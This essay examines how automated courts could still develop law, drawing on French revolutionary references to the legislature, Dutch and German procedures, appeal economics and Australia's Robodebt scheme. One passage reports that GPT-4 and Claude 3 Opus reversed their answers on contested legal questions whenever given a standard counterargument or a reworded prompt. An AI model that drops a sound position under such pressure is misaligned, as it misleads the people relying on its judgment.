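Dutch law lets a legal question reach the Hoge Raad, the country's supreme court, without pausing a case or waiting for a litigant to appeal. The procurator general, an independent official attached to the court, can bring it a final judgment "in the interest of the law". The court's ruling leaves the parties' rights untouched but settles the point for later cases. The procurator general did this 12 times in 2024. A similar procedure would suit an automated court well. If people auditing a sample of unflagged rulings found a bad rule, an official could bring the question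 to a human court even though nobody had appealed. However, this would not help the person whose case revealed the problem unless the law also allowed that case to be reopened.

### Four hundred questions a year

The flag assumed earlier catches 400 of the hypothetical court's 500 novel cases. The table compares that number with what existing courts receive.

| Procedure | Questions a year | Time to an answer | 400 cases as a multiple |
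|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | 580 (2025) | 16.9 months on average | 0.7 |
| EU General Court | 65 (2025) | 10.9 months for the first five judgments | 6 |
| Dutch preliminary questions | 20 (2024) | About a year, the average for all civil cases | 20 |
| French requests for an opinion | About 10 opinions | About three months | 40 |

One automated court would therefore need a reference court that could handle about two-thirds of the EU's caseload. The software also flags 50,375 cases, of which 400 are novel. If it referred them all, the Court of Justice would need about 90 years to close them at its 2025 pace. People have to sift the flagged files first, which is the 8,400 hours of reading estimated earlier. The judges who answer the questions can't do that reading as well, so the design needs a second group of lawyers to do it before any case is referred.

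Grouping cases that raise the same question would help more than hiring judges. If the 400 cases raised 80 different questions, the court would need to give only 80 answers. That is still four times the Dutch number, but a supreme court with a few extra judges could probably manage it. Software could propose the groups, much as the French observatory's staff do by hand. But it might put MacPherson's car in the same group as the boiler, so whoever checks a group should read several of its files, not just the one the software marks as typical.

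The wait affects more people than those in the flagged cases. If 2,000 claims a year depend on a question, about 2,800 will arrive during a 17-month wait. The court can pause them all, which recreates the backlog automation was meant to clear, or decide them under the old rule and keep a list of cases to reopen. A three-month limit like France's would cut the number to 500. But French judges meet that limit while giving about ten opinions a year, and they might not meet it if they had to give 80.

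A language model can read the answer and apply it the day it arrives, but some answers also require the court to collect new information. In 2025 the Hoge Raad, answering a question about evicting tenants who have children, held that the judge must find out whether an eviction would affect children and what is in their interests. An automated court whose claim form had no question about children could not comply until someone changed the form, and someone would also have to check the tenants' answers.

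Other questions are beyond a court's power to settle. Another Dutch judge asked whether adults may see the files from long-closed child-protection cases about them. The Hoge Raad answered that the state must provide a procedure for getting the relevant information, and left the legislature to design it.

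## Sending new legal questions to the legislature

The Hoge Raad left the Dutch legislature to design a new procedure. Revolutionary France wanted its legislators to do much more, including deciding what a statute meant when a court was unsure. This arrangement, the *référé législatif*, is the best-known attempt to keep judges from developing the law, and France abandoned it within fifty years.

### Why the revolutionaries distrusted judges

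Before 1789 the highest courts in France were the parlements, whose judges owned their posts and could delay royal laws by refusing to register them. The parlements also made law through the *arrêt de règlement*. The Conseil d'État's *La prohibition de l'arrêt de règlement* explains that in such a ruling a court decided one dispute and then made its answer a general rule for everyone in the same situation.

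Kings had tried to control the parlements through cassation, the power to quash a judgment that broke the law. Casu (2013), in *Le renvoi préalable*, describes how the revolutionaries adopted cassation to make judges obey the new assembly's statutes. They believed that interpreting a law corrupted it, and that a judge who interpreted one was taking part in legislation.

A law of 16–24 August 1790 therefore forbade courts to make general rules and required them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. Historians call this procedure the optional reference because judges could decide for themselves whether a case called for it. As written, it covered outdated rules as well as unclear ones, so it was broader than most modern procedures for referring questions to a higher court.

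Within months, referral to the legislature became compulsory in some cases. *Adoption des articles 5 à 15 du décret sur le tribunal* records that Le Chapelier read the articles to the assembly on 19 November 1790 and that the deputies adopted them after a short discussion. The articles set up a Tribunal de cassation, which could quash a judgment but had to send the case back to an ordinary court for a new one. If the second judgment matched the first, the tribunal could quash that too. If a third court then decided the same way, the tribunal could not hear the question again until the legislature issued a decree declaring what the law meant. Once the king approved the decree, the tribunal had to follow it in that case.

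Nine days later, according to Casu, Le Chapelier called the case law of the courts "the most detestable of institutions", and the tribunal's job was to eliminate it.

The compulsory reference treated repeated disagreement between courts as the sign that a legal question was new. New York had a somewhat similar rule in the 1890s, when a reversal or a dissent allowed an appeal to the state's top court. By the time a question reached the legislators, courts had ruled on it five times. Such disagreement would hardly ever occur in an automated court. Software that reads new rulings would follow the first quashing, and if it didn't, three identical judgments from the same program would amount to one opinion.

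Le Chapelier's articles also gave legislators a way to learn about the law without waiting for a question. Every year, eight members of the tribunal had to appear before the assembly with a list of its judgments, a short account of each case and the text of the law that supported each decision to quash. An automated court could produce such a list every night, but the list would show only which rules the court had applied. Someone would still have to read it and consider whether those rules were good.

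### Letters to the Committee of Legislation

The revolutionaries had expected doubts about a statute's meaning to be rare. Casu argues that this was their basic mistake, because judges have to interpret a general rule every time they apply it to particular facts. The legislators received a large number of requests for interpretation, found them uninteresting, and often didn't reply.

Casu also quotes a more specific explanation from Hufteau's 1965 history of the procedure. Hufteau thought the procedure was abolished mainly because the lower courts had confused interpreting a law with classifying facts under it. For example, the Revolution had abolished feudal dues, so judges had to decide whether a particular payment was feudal. Each decision classified one payment but also helped define "feudal", and the judges sensed this. An automated court would face the same difficulty in deciding what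 to refer, because deciding whether a car belongs with the mislabelled poison or the steam boiler also helps define the rule.

Much of the correspondence ended up with the Committee of Legislation, which D'Andlau (2020) studies in *Le Comité de législation*. The National Convention, the assembly that governed France from 1792 to 1795, elected 48 members to the committee. They met in the evenings after the main sitting, and at best about twenty came. By the spring of 1794 the committee depended on five or six regulars. The committee was also supposed to draft a civil code and deal with petitions about inheritance, adoption, illegitimate children and crime.

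The committee had no authority to decide legal questions, so its members often replied that it could not give a decision and then offered the individual opinion of some of them. In June 1793 the mayor of Paris asked whether a man could marry his late wife's illegitimate daughter. The committee said no, and claimed to find the answer in principle, morality and the text of the law. D'Andlau thinks it very likely that people who received such opinions treated them as decisions.

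Cambacérès, who chaired the committee and later helped write the Civil Code, explained the practice in his memoirs. The committees of the first revolutionary assembly had issued decisions, and those of the second had agreed to leave questions unanswered. He persuaded his colleagues to take a middle course and issue opinions, because silence from an assembly that held all power might look like a denial of justice. He thought the opinions had saved inexperienced judges from serious errors, and admitted they had brought him much of his influence. The legislators who wrote them were a handful of lawyers, and the full assembly never voted on their answers.

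After the committee took on the supervision of the courts in the summer of 1794, its staff rose from 16 clerks to 171 in well under a year. It also gained the power to free some convicted people, and its decisions sometimes overrode those of the Revolutionary Tribunal. These were emergency powers in the aftermath of the Terror, and few legislatures would copy them. But by then the members had been advising on individual cases for two years, which made it easy to move on to deciding them.

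Formal references from the Tribunal de cassation took more work. One concerned several articles of a January 1794 law that rewrote the rules of inheritance. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, a 39-page report on behalf of a special commission, dealt with it more than three years after the law passed. A legislature could handle a few such references a year, but hardly one for every doubtful clause.

### The judges get the last word

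Article 4 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 1804, reversed the policy. A judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denying justice. Trial judges could therefore no longer set a case aside and refer the question to the legislature in Paris. Portalis, one of the code's drafters, had explained why in his introduction to the draft, which Casu quotes. He wrote that however complete a code may seem, a thousand unexpected questions arise as soon as it is finished, because people keep changing while the laws stay as written.

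Conflicts between the Tribunal de cassation, soon renamed the Court of Cassation, and the lower courts took longer to settle. Under a law of 1807, once the court had quashed two judgments in the same case, the government interpreted the law through its Council of State. A law of 1828 instead let the next lower court decide the case finally, even against the Court of Cassation's view, and required the government to propose a clarifying bill to parliament. The case could then end without waiting for parliament, but lower courts could go on disagreeing about the law until parliament acted. In 1837 legislators abandoned these referrals. After the Court of Cassation quashed a second judgment in a case, with all its chambers sitting together, its view of the law bound the court that received the case.

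By then the court had been doing the legislature's work for decades. The tribunal of 1790 could quash only judgments that openly contradicted a statute, and its reasons consisted of little more than the statute's text. Casu describes how it began to quash judgments that misapplied the law, then judgments that misread it, and to give fuller reasons that other courts could follow. It had been created to abolish case law, but it became the main source of case law because courts needed answers and the legislature wasn't giving them.

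In an automated court, the software has to interpret words like "feudal" or "reasonable" in every case, so if nobody answers the questions it sends, its own interpretations become the law in practice. The Tribunal de cassation was at least made up of people who signed their rulings and could be persuaded to change their minds.

Prussia tried a similar system with specialists. Under its General Code of 1794, a judge who found a law's meaning doubtful had to ask a law commission of royal officials, without naming the parties. The judge had to follow its answer, though the parties could still appeal. The king ended these inquiries in 1798 and told judges to interpret the law themselves. The commission's jurists had fewer distractions than the Convention's deputies, so politicians' boredom can't fully explain why such systems fail.

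### Kieffaber's country without judges

The revolutionaries' idea is relevant again because software might follow a statute in a way that no judge would. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* addresses textualists, who want judges to follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words. Textualists defend their method by appealing to democracy, legitimacy or the US Constitution. Kieffaber argues that each of these reasons either comes down to predictability or has no force in a newly founded country. Human judges make the law unpredictable because they are biased, make mistakes and fill gaps in the text differently. Judge.AI would be far more predictable, so Kieffaber concludes that a consistent textualist should welcome it.

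When a statute uses a word such as "reasonable" or "cruel" that doesn't settle a case, Kieffaber says the machine could flip a coin, provided that it announces the result before anyone acts and then sticks to it. The only remedy for people who dislike an answer would be to ask the legislature to reword the statute or adjust the program.

Kieffaber concedes that judges who see how a rule works out in real disputes may well make better law than legislators who try to foresee everything, and names Cardozo among the judges whom lawyers admire for doing so. Kieffaber replies that good law is not a textualist's concern. That may be a fair challenge to textualists. For anyone who wants to preserve legal development, though, Kieffaber has conceded the main point, because the case for the machine never depended on legislators making law as well as Cardozo did.

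Legislatures have a poor record of changing such rules. New York's legislature could have changed the rule on defective products at any time in the sixty years between the poison case and the Buick case, but left it to the courts. In Germany, the state parliaments had approved the broadcasting fee that charged people twice if they had two homes, and they changed it because the Constitutional Court told them to. If legislatures alone can change the law, people harmed by a statute have to persuade the body that wrote it to change it.

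Kieffaber describes the imagined country as having a civil-law system, as most of the world already does. But France, the model for many of those systems, has required its judges to interpret unclear statutes since 1804. Casu argues that any legal system built on statutes needs an official interpreter. Judge.AI would be that interpreter, and it would be consistent enough to end the kind of disagreements between courts that led France to adopt the compulsory reference. But the French legislature also learned from those disagreements that a statute was unclear.

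Kieffaber has a better argument about access to the law. Courts develop doctrine only on points that someone can afford to litigate. Kieffaber gives the example of a man named Dioguardi, who sued without a lawyer and in poor English. The trial court dismissed his complaint, and although an appeal court revived it, any new legal argument he had may have been lost. With a free machine, he could at least have learned whether he had a claim. If he had none, however, he would have needed to lobby a legislature, which is also easier for people with money and good English.

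### Where the judgment goes

Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* proposes a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that value judgments can move from one person or stage of a decision to another but don't disappear. When a government takes these judgments away from judges, whoever chooses the model, its settings and the wording of the question makes them instead. Coan and Surden are writing about constitutional law, not answering Kieffaber, but their argument applies to Judge.AI.

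They tested it by putting the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The two models mostly agreed with each other. But their answers changed with the wording of the prompt, and both models reversed themselves every time they were given a standard counterargument that a first-year law student could have made. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and current models may change their answers less easily. The two cases were also among the most contested in American law, so the results are weak evidence of how models would handle routine cases such as parking fines.

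Kieffaber admits that whoever builds and maintains Judge.AI could pose a greater threat of concentrated power than judges do. Coan and Surden's test suggests that they could tilt its rulings by changing its instructions, even if language models learn from too much text for anyone to easily slip in enough to tilt them. One sentence telling the program to read exceptions narrowly would decide MacPherson's case for Buick and would also decide thousands of other cases.

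A legislature could respond by publishing the instructions and voting on them as it votes on a statute. That would return the judgment to elected people, at least formally. But like Crootof's programmers, the legislators would have to decide in advance how the machine should handle cases nobody had yet imagined. They could first test a draft on old cases to see which outcomes changed. That would catch some surprises, but it would not reveal questions that none of those cases raised.

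### What faster drafting would cure

In the hypothetical court, flagging and then sifting cases identifies 400 novel ones a year, which might raise 80 different questions. A language model, which Jacqueminot's commission did not have, could draft a bill on each question within a day. It could also set out the alternatives and list the past rulings that would come out differently under each one.

This would relieve part of the problem of volume. Debating each question for an hour would take 80 hours a year, which a legislature could make time for if it wanted to. Britain's Parliament usually passes only a few dozen Acts a year, but a single annual bill could answer all 80 questions. The sifting matters more than the drafting, because a legislature could not spend an hour on each of the 50,375 flagged files. French judges did not sift the doubts they sent to Paris.

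A bill with 80 machine-written answers would have the same problem as the Committee of Legislation. Most members would vote for it without reading it, so the few who had worked on it, or the people who had instructed the drafting software, would in effect have made the law. Members could guard against this by requiring a separate vote wherever the software had found two defensible answers. Those votes would take time, so the more seriously members took the task, the less time the fast drafting would save.

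Drafting is often the shortest part of the delay. The compulsory reference was slow partly because courts had to rule five times first, and an automated court could avoid that by referring a question when it first came up. Legislators would still have to agree on an answer. If they settled 20 of each year's 80 questions, 300 would be waiting after five years. Courts also can't hold every doubtful case until parliament acts. Article 4 forbids human judges to do this, so a machine would have to rule under existing law and perhaps reopen the case later.

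Faster drafting won't make legislators more interested in the questions. Few voters care whether a wheel-maker owes a duty to someone who bought the car from a dealer. Software might even make the questions easier to neglect. Under the decree of 1790, an unanswered question left a lawsuit undecided, and both parties had good reason to complain. If the machine applies the old rule, no case is left pending and nobody has to be told that a question exists. It would help to give the legislature a deadline, perhaps six months, after which the question would pass to a human court. Judging by the French experience, most questions would end up with the court, but they would at least get an answer.

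A quick answer from the legislature can still change the law in a pending case. The decree of 1790 treated the legislature's answer as a statement of what the law had always meant, so it applied to the parties whose case had raised the question. Courts also apply new rules to past conduct. Buick built the car before Cardozo announced the rule that made the company liable. But Buick had argued its side before judges with no stake in the result. Legislators can answer a question without hearing either party, and they may know who stands to gain. When the automated court is a tax office, their own government's revenue depends on the answer.

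Prussia's rule against naming the parties offers some protection, although legislators would recognise a large company or a famous dispute from the facts. They could also follow the French law of 1828 by letting the court finish the case and changing the rule only for the future. That is fairer to the losing side, but the person who raised the question gains nothing from the answer, so people will raise fewer questions.

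Some questions suit a legislature better than any court. When the Hoge Raad held that adults must have a way to get information from their old child-protection files, someone had to set up an office, pay for it and decide how long to keep the records. A court can't do that well, and an elected body has a better claim to choose a time limit or a sum of money. If ten of the 80 questions were of this kind, a legislature with machine-drafted bills could probably answer that many every year. The other 70 could go to a human court, and legislators who disliked its answers could still overturn them by statute.

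## Which machine rulings reach human appeal courts

Novelty flags and referrals depend on software or an official noticing a legal question and passing it on. If the appeal courts stay human, the losing party can raise the question by appealing. Most countries already have the necessary judges and procedures, so this would be among the easiest designs to adopt. But appeal judges can develop the law only in cases that are appealed, and people decide whether to appeal for reasons that often have little to do with whether the law needs changing.

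### When an appeal is worth the trouble

A litigant who cares only about the case at hand has reason to appeal if

$$pS>C$$

Here $p$ is the chance of winning the appeal, $S$ is the amount at stake and $C$ is the cost, including time and worry as well as fees.

Small stakes make this condition hard to meet. From 2015 to 2020, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used software to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The average debt was A$2,184, according to LSJ's *Bringing robo-debts before the law*. If contesting a debt of that size takes A$500 worth of time and effort, it makes sense only for someone with more than a 23 percent chance of winning. People who ask a court to change settled law seldom have odds that good. Yet if 10,000 people owe similar debts under the same rule, a 10 percent chance of overturning the rule is worth about A$2.2 million to them as a group.

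Some litigants have a stake in the rule as well as the case. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, contrasts "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car crash, with "repeat players", such as an insurer that handles thousands of similar claims. A repeat player has reason to appeal if

$$p(S+V)-(1-p)L>C$$

where $V$ is what a favourable precedent would be worth in later cases and $L$ is what an unfavourable one would cost. For a one-shotter, both are usually zero. For a government agency, they can be far larger than the sum in dispute.

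*Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) notes that the Australian government expected Robodebt to raise A$2.1 billion. Suppose the government had lost a case over one average debt and had a 99 percent chance of winning on appeal. A win would have recovered A$2,184 and perhaps little more, since officials were already acting on their own reading of the law. Appealing would also have carried a 1 percent risk of losing the whole A$2.1 billion, an expected loss of A$21 million. On those assumptions, it was in the government's financial interest to accept the defeat quietly.

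Galanter expected repeat players to settle cases that might produce a bad rule for them and fight those that might produce a good one, so that precedent would gradually favour them. But they sometimes misjudge which cases to fight, as Buick did with MacPherson's. The judge at MacPherson's first trial dismissed his claim, but he won a second trial on appeal, and the jury awarded him about $5,000. Buick could have paid and kept the question from New York's highest court. Instead it appealed, and the court upheld the award and discarded the old rule.

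### Disputes that end early

Most disputes end before any judge rules on them. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, give the standard account of which ones don't. Each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, with some error, and they settle unless the plaintiff is much the more optimistic of the two:

$$P_{\text{plaintiff}}-P_{\text{defendant}}>\frac{K}{J}$$

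$K$ is what the two sides together would save by settling, and $J$ is the sum a court would award. If $K$ is $4,000 and $J$ is $10,000, the case will reach judgment only if the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 40 percentage points. Differences that large are most likely when a case could go either way, so the disputes that reach judgment tend to be close ones.

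The model assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, can bargain and are predicting the same legal standard. Automation would affect both sides of the inequality. A ruling from software costs very little, so $K$ shrinks and more disputes should go to judgment. But if both sides can run a similar program beforehand, their estimates will converge and they will be more likely to settle.

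Both programs would predict that someone in MacPherson's position would lose under existing law. He would have almost nothing to bargain with, and might accept a token payment or never file suit. The two sides could still disagree about what human appeal judges would do, but taking the case to those judges would cost as much as before.

### Nothing wrong with the ruling

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, treats appeals as a cheap way to find mistakes. Losing parties often know whether the court made one, for instance because it ignored a document. If appeal judges reverse wrong rulings more often than right ones, parties who were wrongly ruled against will tend to appeal and the rest will tend not to. The state can strengthen this tendency by charging a fee for appeals or subsidizing them. It then pays to review only some of the rulings, which may cost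 less than making every trial more careful.

This works only if there are errors and the losing parties can recognise them. Accurate software makes fewer errors, and fluent reasons can make the remaining errors harder to spot. When the software correctly applies an outdated rule, such as Germany's double broadcasting fee, it makes no error. An appellant can still ask the judges to change the rule, if they have that power. But until such an appeal succeeds, it looks much like a hopeless one, so an appeal fee high enough to discourage hopeless appeals will discourage it too.

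### Wearing down a bad rule

Two more optimistic articles from 1977 argue that litigation tends to replace inefficient rules even if judges aren't trying to. A rule is inefficient if it leaves people worse off overall than an alternative would.

In *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?*, Rubin argues that how a legal rule changes depends on which parties expect to be in court again. If both sides do, an inefficient rule costs one of them more than it benefits the other, so the side it hurts keeps challenging it until a court overturns it. If only one side does, the law moves towards rules that favour that side, whether or not they are efficient. If neither does, the rule stays. An automated court that mostly heard disputes between individuals and agencies or companies would fit the second case.

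Priest's *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* argues that courts reconsider inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, even without repeat players. Inefficient rules lead to larger losses, and people are more willing to litigate over larger losses. Efficient rules would therefore last longer even if judges ruled at random. Suppose an inefficient rule leads to 100 judgments a year, an efficient one leads to 50, and one judgment in 100 replaces the rule in force. The inefficient rule then lasts one year on average, and the efficient one lasts two.

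Priest's mechanism depends on judges sometimes departing from the rule. If the software never does, only appeals can change the rule. With appeals in 2 percent of cases and the same one-in-100 chance of a new rule, the bad rule lasts 50 years on average and the good one 100. The good rule is still in force two-thirds of the time, but each change takes 50 times as long. The comparison overstates the effect of human trial judges, because their departures from precedent set no binding precedent themselves. But those departures give the side that relied on the old rule a reason to appeal, as Buick did.

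### How many people appeal

*Appeal Rates and Outcomes in Tried and Nontried Cases* (Eisenberg 2004) covers US federal civil lawsuits that ended between 1988 and 2000. The parties appealed about 11 percent of all cases and about 40 percent of those that went to trial. Many of these litigants had lawyers and a lot of money at stake.

Automated debt notices lead to far fewer appeals. Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) reports, from a Senate hearing, that 450 people took robodebts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal between July 2016 and March 2018. The tribunal had decided 416 of the cases and set aside 141 of the debts. The department's spokeswoman replied, in SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, that the 141 were less than 0.1 percent of the reviews that had ended in a debt. If so, there were more than 141,000 such reviews,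 and at most about 0.3 percent of them reached the tribunal.

By March 2019, according to LSJ, the Australian government had issued about 500,000 robodebts, reduced 57,386 of them and waived 31,160 in full. Once an agency has waived a debt, a tribunal has nothing to rule on. People who are refused US disability benefits appeal much more often, partly because a win can bring years of monthly payments.

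People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Afane and colleagues report that Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud, and that many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. People had 30 days to appeal, but the state had sent many notices to online accounts they no longer checked. A reliable appeal rate for Michigan is hard to find, and a low one would be poor evidence that people accepted the decisions. The law changed through a class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in which Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution.

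The next table applies three appeal rates to the hypothetical court's million cases and assumes that people appeal novel cases as often as routine ones. The last column covers the 100 novel cases that the example flag misses.

| Appeal rate | Appeals a year without a flag | Novel cases appealed, out of 500 | Novel cases appealed, out of the 100 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Robodebt, at most) | 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
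| 2% (illustrative) | 20,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 11% (US federal civil cases) | 110,000 | 55 | 11 |

At a 2 percent appeal rate, the appeal judges would have to find 10 novel cases among 20,000, which is the same ratio as before, one in 2,000. The share of novel cases could be higher if lawyers seek out cases that raise interesting questions, or lower if everyone tells losing parties that the law is clear.

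A question that keeps coming up is more likely to reach the appeal court as the years pass. If the 500 novel cases each year raise the same 100 questions, five cases each, then at a 2 percent appeal rate each question has about a 10 percent chance of reaching the court in a given year and a 64 percent chance within ten years. At a 0.3 percent appeal rate, the ten-year chance is 14 percent.

### 431 rulings that ended nothing

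Robodebt should have been an easy case for appeals, because it involved an ordinary legal error. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. But benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight, so a student who had worked only in the summer could seem to have hidden income all year. The student then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from 2010. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*.

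Carney, a part-time member of the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). All of these decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions.

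A second-tier decision would usually have been public, but the department never asked for one. It accepted each loss and continued to average other people's income. In May 2018 it received advice not to appeal one decision because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". People who had won against the department had no reason to appeal either. The first robodebt case decided at the second tier came from an applicant who had won but thought the recalculated debt was still too high, according to Austaxpolicy.

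The 114 decisions in its favour helped the department defend its conduct, although a royal commission later found that they had not considered the relevant statutes and legal principles, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Carney calls the department's conduct "administrative non-acquiescence", an American term for obeying a ruling in one case while leaving the policy unchanged. An automated court's operator could do the same by correcting the appellant's result without changing the software.

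The head of the department's appeals branch told the commission she had not read the 2017 ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is about 33 per person. A language model could now read them all and report that hundreds had rejected the same method. But faster reading might have changed little, because the department's lawyers had reviewed adverse decisions and chosen not to challenge them.

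Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case in the Federal Court, *Deanna Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2019). The government conceded, the court declared the debt unlawful in November 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020. Carney gives several reasons why no one had brought a successful test case sooner. People generally had to exhaust their tribunal appeals before going to court, and those who pursued these appeals to the end often won, which left few suitable cases. Many people had good reasons not to come forward. Welfare rights groups, which knew this area of law best, feared losing their government funding.

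A class action followed. According to the law firm Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' lawyers worked on a no-win-no-fee basis and agreed to cover the government's costs if the claimants lost. The judge approved A$8.4 million in legal fees, the value of about 3,800 average robodebts, so no single debtor would have paid for the case. The judge also wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*). The litigation outlasted the scheme by years. In June 2026, the court was still dealing with a new settlement, after evidence from the royal commission had reopened the first (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

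If appeals took this long to stop a plain legal error affecting half a million people, they would probably do worse against a rule that the software applied correctly.

### An answer after the parties have gone

A company can also keep a question from a top court by paying off the claimant whose case has got that far. In 2024 Germany gave its Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil cases, a way to answer regardless. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2024) sets out the steps:

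1. An appeal reaches the court and raises legal questions that matter to many other cases.
2. Once the other side has replied, or a month after it received the grounds of appeal, the court may declare the appeal a leading-decision case. Its order states the facts and the questions.
3. Lower courts may pause cases that depend on those questions, unless a party objects and shows weighty reasons.
4. If the appeal ends without a reasoned judgment, because the parties settle or the appellant withdraws, the court answers the questions anyway. It holds no hearing, and its reasons deal only with the law.

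When several appeals are pending, the court can choose the one that raises the widest range of open questions, according to a Bundestag committee report. Its answers guide lower courts, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expects the procedure to stop parties from settling early to avoid a ruling.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice first used its new power on 31 October 2024, the day the law took effect, in a case about data scraped from Facebook (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024). *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025) reports that the case didn't settle and the court answered the questions in an ordinary judgment. The procedure may work partly by deterring settlements, since a company gains less from paying off a claimant if the court will rule anyway.

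One weakness of the procedure is that the judges may have to answer the legal question after hearing only one side, if the other never replied. A larger weakness is that someone must first take a case all the way to the top court, so it would not have applied to Robodebt, where the department never appealed. The procedure also covers only the civil and labour courts. The Bundestag excluded the social, administrative and tax courts, which hear most disputes about benefits and taxes, and tax assessments are Germany's most heavily automated decisions. A country with automated courts could extend the procedure to every level of appeal, so that the first human judge to see a new question could answer it even if the agency cancelled the debt.

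### Free appeals and public appellants

Making appeals free may not be enough to get people to appeal. Applying to the Australian tribunal was already free, but people were put off by the effort of finding old payslips and, as Carney describes it, by the fear of having done something wrong and the assumption that the government must know what it was doing. Free appeals would also bring up mostly routine cases. If they tripled the hypothetical court's appeal rate to 6 percent, the judges would get 60,000 appeals, of which 30 would be novel.

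The state could instead pay for a lawyer when the appellant wants the law changed. Someone would have to read each appeal to see whether it contains such an argument. At ten minutes each, 20,000 appeals would take about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two people. Most people without a lawyer would not know to make the argument, so the readers should look for grounds for it themselves.

A public appellant, an independent office with the right to appeal machine rulings on legal questions, would deal more directly with the gap between one person's stake and everyone's. It would be like the Dutch procurator general but able to act at the first level of appeal. To avoid the obstacles that held up Australia's lawyers, it would need access to every ruling, the right to appeal without finding a willing litigant, and a budget that the agency being challenged doesn't control. Software could help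 by grouping rulings that rest on the same rule. The office would still choose which questions to raise, so it could miss any that its staff didn't think of.

Australia has given some of this role to the body that replaced the tribunal in 2024. Its president must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law and must report systemic problems to ministers. The president can also send a new case that raises an important issue to a senior panel, whose ruling the other members must consider in similar cases. Officials must take part in the panel's hearings. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these changes, would like to think that the old tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017 if the changes had been in place.

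That may be right, because Carney's ruling had already identified the problem. But the president can send a decided case to the panel only if a party applies, so if neither does, the question has to wait for the next case. Kyrou also concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling on terms that suited the applicant. The president could then have told ministers and the Administrative Review Council, a supervisory body, about the problem, but neither could have ruled on the legal question the way Germany's top court now can. In May 2025 the council opened an inquiry into whether the new body's reviews of social security decisions are working.

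### If legal help costs almost nothing

AI could raise appeal rates even without any reform. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) expects it to cause a boom in litigation. One estimate in the article is that Americans leave 120 million legal problems unresolved each year. Before people can sue, they have to notice that they have been harmed, see someone else as responsible and recognise a legal claim. Arbel asked a chatbot what to do about a landlord who wanted a tenant to pay for mould removal, and even its generic answer covered all three steps. The same software can then write the letters and court papers. Arbel thinks that litigation could double, and invites readers to reject the argument if they see no clear effect within five to eight years.

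Cheap AI help lowers $C$ in the appeal condition. If contesting a robodebt took A$50 worth of effort instead of A$500, a 2.3 percent chance of success would justify it, and many more people could challenge settled law. AI advice may also lower their estimate of $p$, because most people with a new argument are likely to lose, and an accurate program will predict that. Some would go ahead anyway because trying would take so little effort. Arbel judged the models of 2024 to be below the median lawyer. Current models are far better, which makes a boom more likely.

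Arbel worries most about how courts would respond. When cases surge, judges and legislators tend to adjust what Arbel calls "legal thermostats", such as fees, the detail a complaint must contain and the definition of the right itself. After US prisoners filed more lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress required them to exhaust their prison's complaints procedure before suing. The Supreme Court later demanded more convincing complaints, which mainly affected people without lawyers. Arbel also cites Huang's finding that a surge of administrative cases led federal appeal judges to scrutinise other civil rulings less closely.

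An automated court could accept any number of claims, so the pressure would move to the human judges who hear its appeals. Suppose cheap help with appeals raised the hypothetical court's appeal rate from 2 to 10 percent. That would produce 100,000 appeals, 50 of them novel. At five hours each, the appeals would require about 300 judges, compared with 60 at the lower rate, to cover 500,000 hours of work. A legislature unwilling to pay for that many judges might require a fee, permission to appeal or a minimum sum, and any of these would keep out novel cases along with routine ones. Judges could also reduce their workload by narrowing the law, for example by requiring proof of carelessness where a claimant once had to prove only harm. Heavy caseloads would then be driving legal development, which Arbel notes would be hard for outsiders to detect.

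Arbel's answer is to give judges AI tools as well, which could summarise filings and answer questions about long documents while people still made the decisions. This would help an appeal court more than higher fees would, especially if the software also grouped appeals by legal question. But with 100,000 appeals a year, the court would be tempted to let software choose which ones a judge should read. The court would then need its own novelty flag, which would have the same difficulty recognising an outdated rule.

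## What is lost when lower courts no longer disagree

A higher court learns from an appeal how a rule worked in one case. If several lower courts have already answered the same question, the higher court can also compare their answers. American lawyers call this process percolation, and some US Supreme Court justices prefer to wait for it before settling a question. If every lower court runs the same program, they will all give the same answer, and the higher court will have nothing to compare.

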